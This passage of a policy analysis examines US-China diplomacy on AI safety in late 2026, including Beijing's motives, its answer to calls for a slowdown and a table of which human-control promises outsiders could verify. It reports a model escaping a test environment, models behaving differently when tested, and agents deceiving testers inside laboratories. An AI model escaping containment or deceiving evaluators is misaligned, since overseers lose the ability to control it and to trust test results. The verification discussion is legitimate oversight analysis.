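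A third reading is that promises on AI safety are part of keeping Trump friendly in order to stop US chip restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' report on the summit, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, presents Xi's unusual warmth as perhaps his best way to stop such measures.

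These motives can coexist, and the Shenzhen meeting does little to distinguish them. Xi repeated his call for human control despite the new chip rules, which might mean that his concern is sincere, but he would have done the same if he wanted the rules softened. TC260's Framework is better evidence of concern, because its detailed advice on permissions and emergency stops is unlikely to have been written to impress foreign governments. To show that it is willing to cooperate, Beijing would have to do something harder than give a speech, such as reporting an embarrassing accident at a Chinese laboratory before anyone else found out.

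Low expectations may also explain why both sides have chosen such vague language. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks.

### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 prominent figures in American AI companies called for slower development, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said progress "should be slower". Asked about these calls on 15 September, Guo replied that faster progress made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat. He did not endorse a slower pace. He said no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

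This answer fits the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's report, published the same day, that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. If they are right, better safeguards are enough, and a pause would give up economic growth for little gain in safety.

It also reflects suspicion about who would benefit. ETV Bharat reported that Beijing had criticised a call from Anthropic's chief executive to curb China's AI development. The security minister's September article accused countries that lead in AI of restricting technology in the name of national security. A slowdown that froze today's positions would favour the United States if, as McGuire says, it is ahead and China believes it can catch up. Bessent gave the suspicion some support when he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

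Trump suspects the opposite. He dismissed the September warnings as a scam and claimed China would gain from efforts to restrict AI. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", a position that would rule out the leading role Guo wants for the United Nations.

Both suspicions are reasonable if a pause binds only one side. In a joint pause, each side would need to confirm that the other had stopped, and neither government has proposed a way to do that. The warnings could also be true whatever the American motives are, since a company that profits from a slowdown can still be right that its models are becoming harder to control.

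### What an outsider could check

Different promises about human control would leave different evidence, and a foreign government could see only some of it.

| Promise | Evidence that a government is keeping it | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| No self-copying systems | Repeated tests in which a model has the means to copy itself and does not | Published models, by running the tests again; closed models only as far as the developer allows |
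| Incident notices | Notices that match what victims and researchers find independently | Incidents that reach foreign networks, but not those that stay inside a laboratory |
| Tests before release | Methods, dates and results, including failures | Results for published models, but not whether the developer tested before release |
| Ability to shut a system down | A drill in which the operator stops a running service | Online services, but not copies that other people run |
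| A human in major military decisions | Records of who approved what, and how long they had | Almost nothing |

Published weights are outsiders' best source of evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3, without needing a treaty or a Chinese invitation, and found that the model could escape a test environment. If Chinese companies respond to export controls or commercial pressure by keeping more models closed, foreign testers will lose some of this access.

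Even good access has limits, because some models behave differently in tests. A shutdown drill that cuts power or network access from outside is harder to fake, but it would show only that somebody can stop the service. The result would be the same whether the order came from the customer, an engineer or a Party secretary, so foreign observers could confirm human control without learning who holds it.

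The largest gap is inside companies, where an agent may escape or a model may deceive its testers without harming anyone abroad. Independent monitors with access to staff and internal logs could report such cases. Reuters noted that China has not proposed such monitors, and none of the Chinese statements in the MIRI memo proposes them. Either government would find it hard to accept foreign monitors, because someone who can read a laboratory's safety logs may also learn how to copy its models.

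A smaller step would be for each country to appoint its own monitors and agree on what they must record. Triolo suggests that technical staff for the incident channel could work through existing AI safety institutions. One Chinese candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leaders include Yi Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its scientists could compare methods with American testers without settling whose values a model should follow. They would also need permission to report a Chinese failure to foreigners, and the official responsible for granting it might have his own reasons to refuse.
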